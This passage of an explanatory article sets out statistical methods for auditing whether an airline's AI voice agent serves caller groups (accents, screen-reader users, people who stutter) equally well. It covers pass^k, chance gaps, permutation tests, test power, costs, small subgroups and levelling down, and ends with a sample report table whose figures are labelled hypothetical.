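A high pass^k can also hide callers whom the agent always fails. Suppose the agent always understands four in five callers with a certain accent and never understands the fifth. Calculated for each caller, the group's pass^5 is 80%, even though one caller in five can never change her flight. If every caller instead had an 80% chance on each attempt, the group's pass^5 would be 33%. The airline should therefore also report how many callers and bookings had no successes. The runs for pass^k have to come from simulation, because real participants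 would learn a task by repeating it.

### Gaps produced by chance

Some group will score lowest even if the agent serves everyone equally well. If the true success rate were 80% for each of six groups, the measured gap between the best and worst groups would still average about 6 points with 294 independent tasks per group, and about 14 points with 50.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe how this effect misled them in an earlier draft. They test decisions about people, such as whether to shortlist a job applicant or approve a loan, rather than how well an agent serves its user, but the same statistics apply. Each model judged the same profiles under names that suggested six combinations of race and gender. They compared the spread of the six scores with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as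 evidence of substantial disparity. But six random scores tend to spread further apart than two, and with normally distributed noise the ratio averages 2.25 even when the names make no difference.

Their correction compares the spread across the six groups with the spread that repeated runs would produce across six groups. They also shuffle the group labels within each set of matched profiles to see how often chance alone produces group averages this different. Of 34 tests across four models, only four tests still showed a significant difference after they allowed for the number of tests, and all four were about hiring. The differences were small, at 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and names associated with white men scored lowest.

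Morla and colleagues also calculate that, with 24 profiles and two runs of each, they had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise between runs, but only a 66% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. They recommend 36 profiles with three runs of each, which raises the chance of detecting the smaller effect to 97%.

The airline could apply the same shuffling test to its results, provided that it moves whole people between groups and keeps each person's four tasks together. Chance could explain much of the gap that Baali and Raj found using synthetic American and British voices, male and female. The worst of these four groups scored up to 15.3 points below the reference voices, but each group had only about 80 calls, so the margin of error on that gap is about 15 points. The gap was also the largest of 39 such comparisons, and three of the four groups came last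 with at least one version of the agent, as one would expect if chance played a large part. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) reports a 9.3-point gap between the best- and worst-served simulated users of phone agents, which needs the same check.

### The average, the gap or the worst-served group

A company that wants to choose an agent by a single figure could use the average, the largest gap between groups, or the result for the worst-served group. Each figure can favour a different agent, as in this invented example.

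| Tasks completed (%) | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (70% of callers) | 92 | 86 | 76 |
| Group 2 (20%) | 88 | 85 | 75 |
| Group 3 (10%) | 70 | 81 | 74 |
| Average over callers | 89 | 85 | 76 |
| Largest gap (points) | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Worst-served group | 70 | 81 | 74 |

Agent X has the best average and would fail the fewest calls overall, but it would fail three in ten calls from group 3. Agent Z has the smallest gap between groups because it serves all of them badly. Agent Y is best for the worst-served group, but its average is about four points lower than Agent X's.

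The result for the worst-served group is the most useful of the three for deciding whether an agent is good enough to release, because it shows the lowest reliability that any group of customers would have to accept. But the lowest of several measured results tends to be below the true rate, by about 7 points on average when six equally well-served groups are tested on 50 tasks each. It also leaves out every other group, including one served almost as badly.

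The company should therefore publish each group's result with its margin of error. Similarly, Baali and Raj report the worst group's pass rate beside the overall score and don't combine the two.

### Cost, small groups and levelling down

The simulated part of such a test is cheap. Meyer and colleagues estimate that the agents in their study cost 1.6 to 20.8 cents per call. If the airline ran 300 bookings in six voices, five times each, the 9,000 calls would cost roughly $140 to $1,900, plus the cost of the simulated callers. Real participants cost more. Paying 708 people (six groups of 118) £15 each would cost about £10,600, plus the cost of recruiting them and running the sessions. An airline could easily afford this, but a small developer might need to start with the two groups that had the most failures in simulation. A supplier could also run the test once and share the results with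 every company that uses its agent.

For some groups, no affordable test will be large enough to measure reliability precisely. *KAISEN* (2026) audited models that predict patients' health risks. None of its 78 subgroups was large enough to detect a five-point gap reliably, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30 people. If an agent makes no silent errors in 30 independent calls, its true silent-error rate could still be almost 10%.

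This is a reason to report such a group as unresolved rather than leave it out. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends doing so and also reporting the group's size, its margin of error and the smallest gap the test could have detected. When the researchers planted a 15-point gap in their data, their method confirmed it in about 9% of runs with a subgroup of five and about 95% with a subgroup of 120. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* describes a statistical model that gives usable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But such models draw on data from related groups, so they could hide a problem that only one combination of traits causes. The airline should also listen to the calls. A dozen recordings may be enough to show that the agent interrupts people who stutter, even if they are too few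 to show how often.

A more serious objection is that a team could narrow the gap by making the agent worse for the people it serves best, which is known as levelling down. The airline can prevent this by setting a minimum reliability for every group and rejecting any change that lowers one group's results without helping another.

A change can be worth making even if it makes the agent less convenient for well-served callers. Reading the date back might add five seconds to every call but prevent many wrong bookings for callers whom the agent often mishears. This differs from levelling down, which makes well-served callers worse off without helping anyone else.

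### A sample report

The table at the end shows what the airline might publish. All its figures are hypothetical, and for simplicity each caller belongs to only one of five groups. Leaving out the interval, the first four rows of percentages below the share of callers add up to 100% for each group. The intervals account for each person doing four tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's results. To estimate uncaught errors, the airline multiplies each group's silent error rate by the share of planted errors that the group missed.

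The average success rate, weighted by each group's share of callers, is 87%, which would satisfy an airline with a target of 85%. Nobody catches the error in 2% of calls. Compared with Southern English callers, the success rate is 10 points lower for Glaswegian callers and 12 points lower for speakers of Nigerian English, and both groups need about one more turn per call.

Screen-reader users' success rate is close to the Southern English callers', and their slightly higher rate of silent errors could be due to chance. But they caught only 32% of the planted errors, compared with 60%, and took about six times as long to check a booking. They therefore have the highest estimated rate of uncaught errors, which a report on task completion alone would not show. Better speech recognition would do little to reduce this rate, so the airline should first make its confirmations easier to check with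 a screen reader.

The result for people who stutter is inconclusive because only 12 were tested, and their true success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 84%. The high share of visible failures is still a reason to listen to their calls, since the agent may be answering before they have finished. Baali and Raj raised one agent's score from 24% to 45% just by making it wait 1.1 seconds instead of 0.4 after the caller stopped speaking. The airline should therefore publish the agent's version and settings with the table and repeat the test when either changes.

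| **Hypothetical results** | Southern English | Glaswegian | Nigerian English | Screen-reader users | People who stutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (tasks) | 118 (472) | 118 (472) | 118 (472) | 118 (472) | 12 (48) |
| Share of callers (%) | 80 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Success (%) | 89 | 79 | 77 | 86 | 67 |
| 95% interval for success | 85–93 | 74–84 | 72–82 | 82–90 | 50–84 |
| Wrong action, corrected during the call (%) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
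| Visible failure (%) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Silent error (%) | 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Planted errors caught (%) | 60 | 58 | 61 | 32 | 58 |
| Estimated uncaught errors (%) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Extra turns per call | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Median time to check a booking (seconds) | 15 | 14 | 16 | 95 | 15 |
| pass^5 in simulation (%) | 68 | 46 | 44 | not simulated | not simulated |
| Status | reference | gap found | gap found | gap in detection | unresolved |
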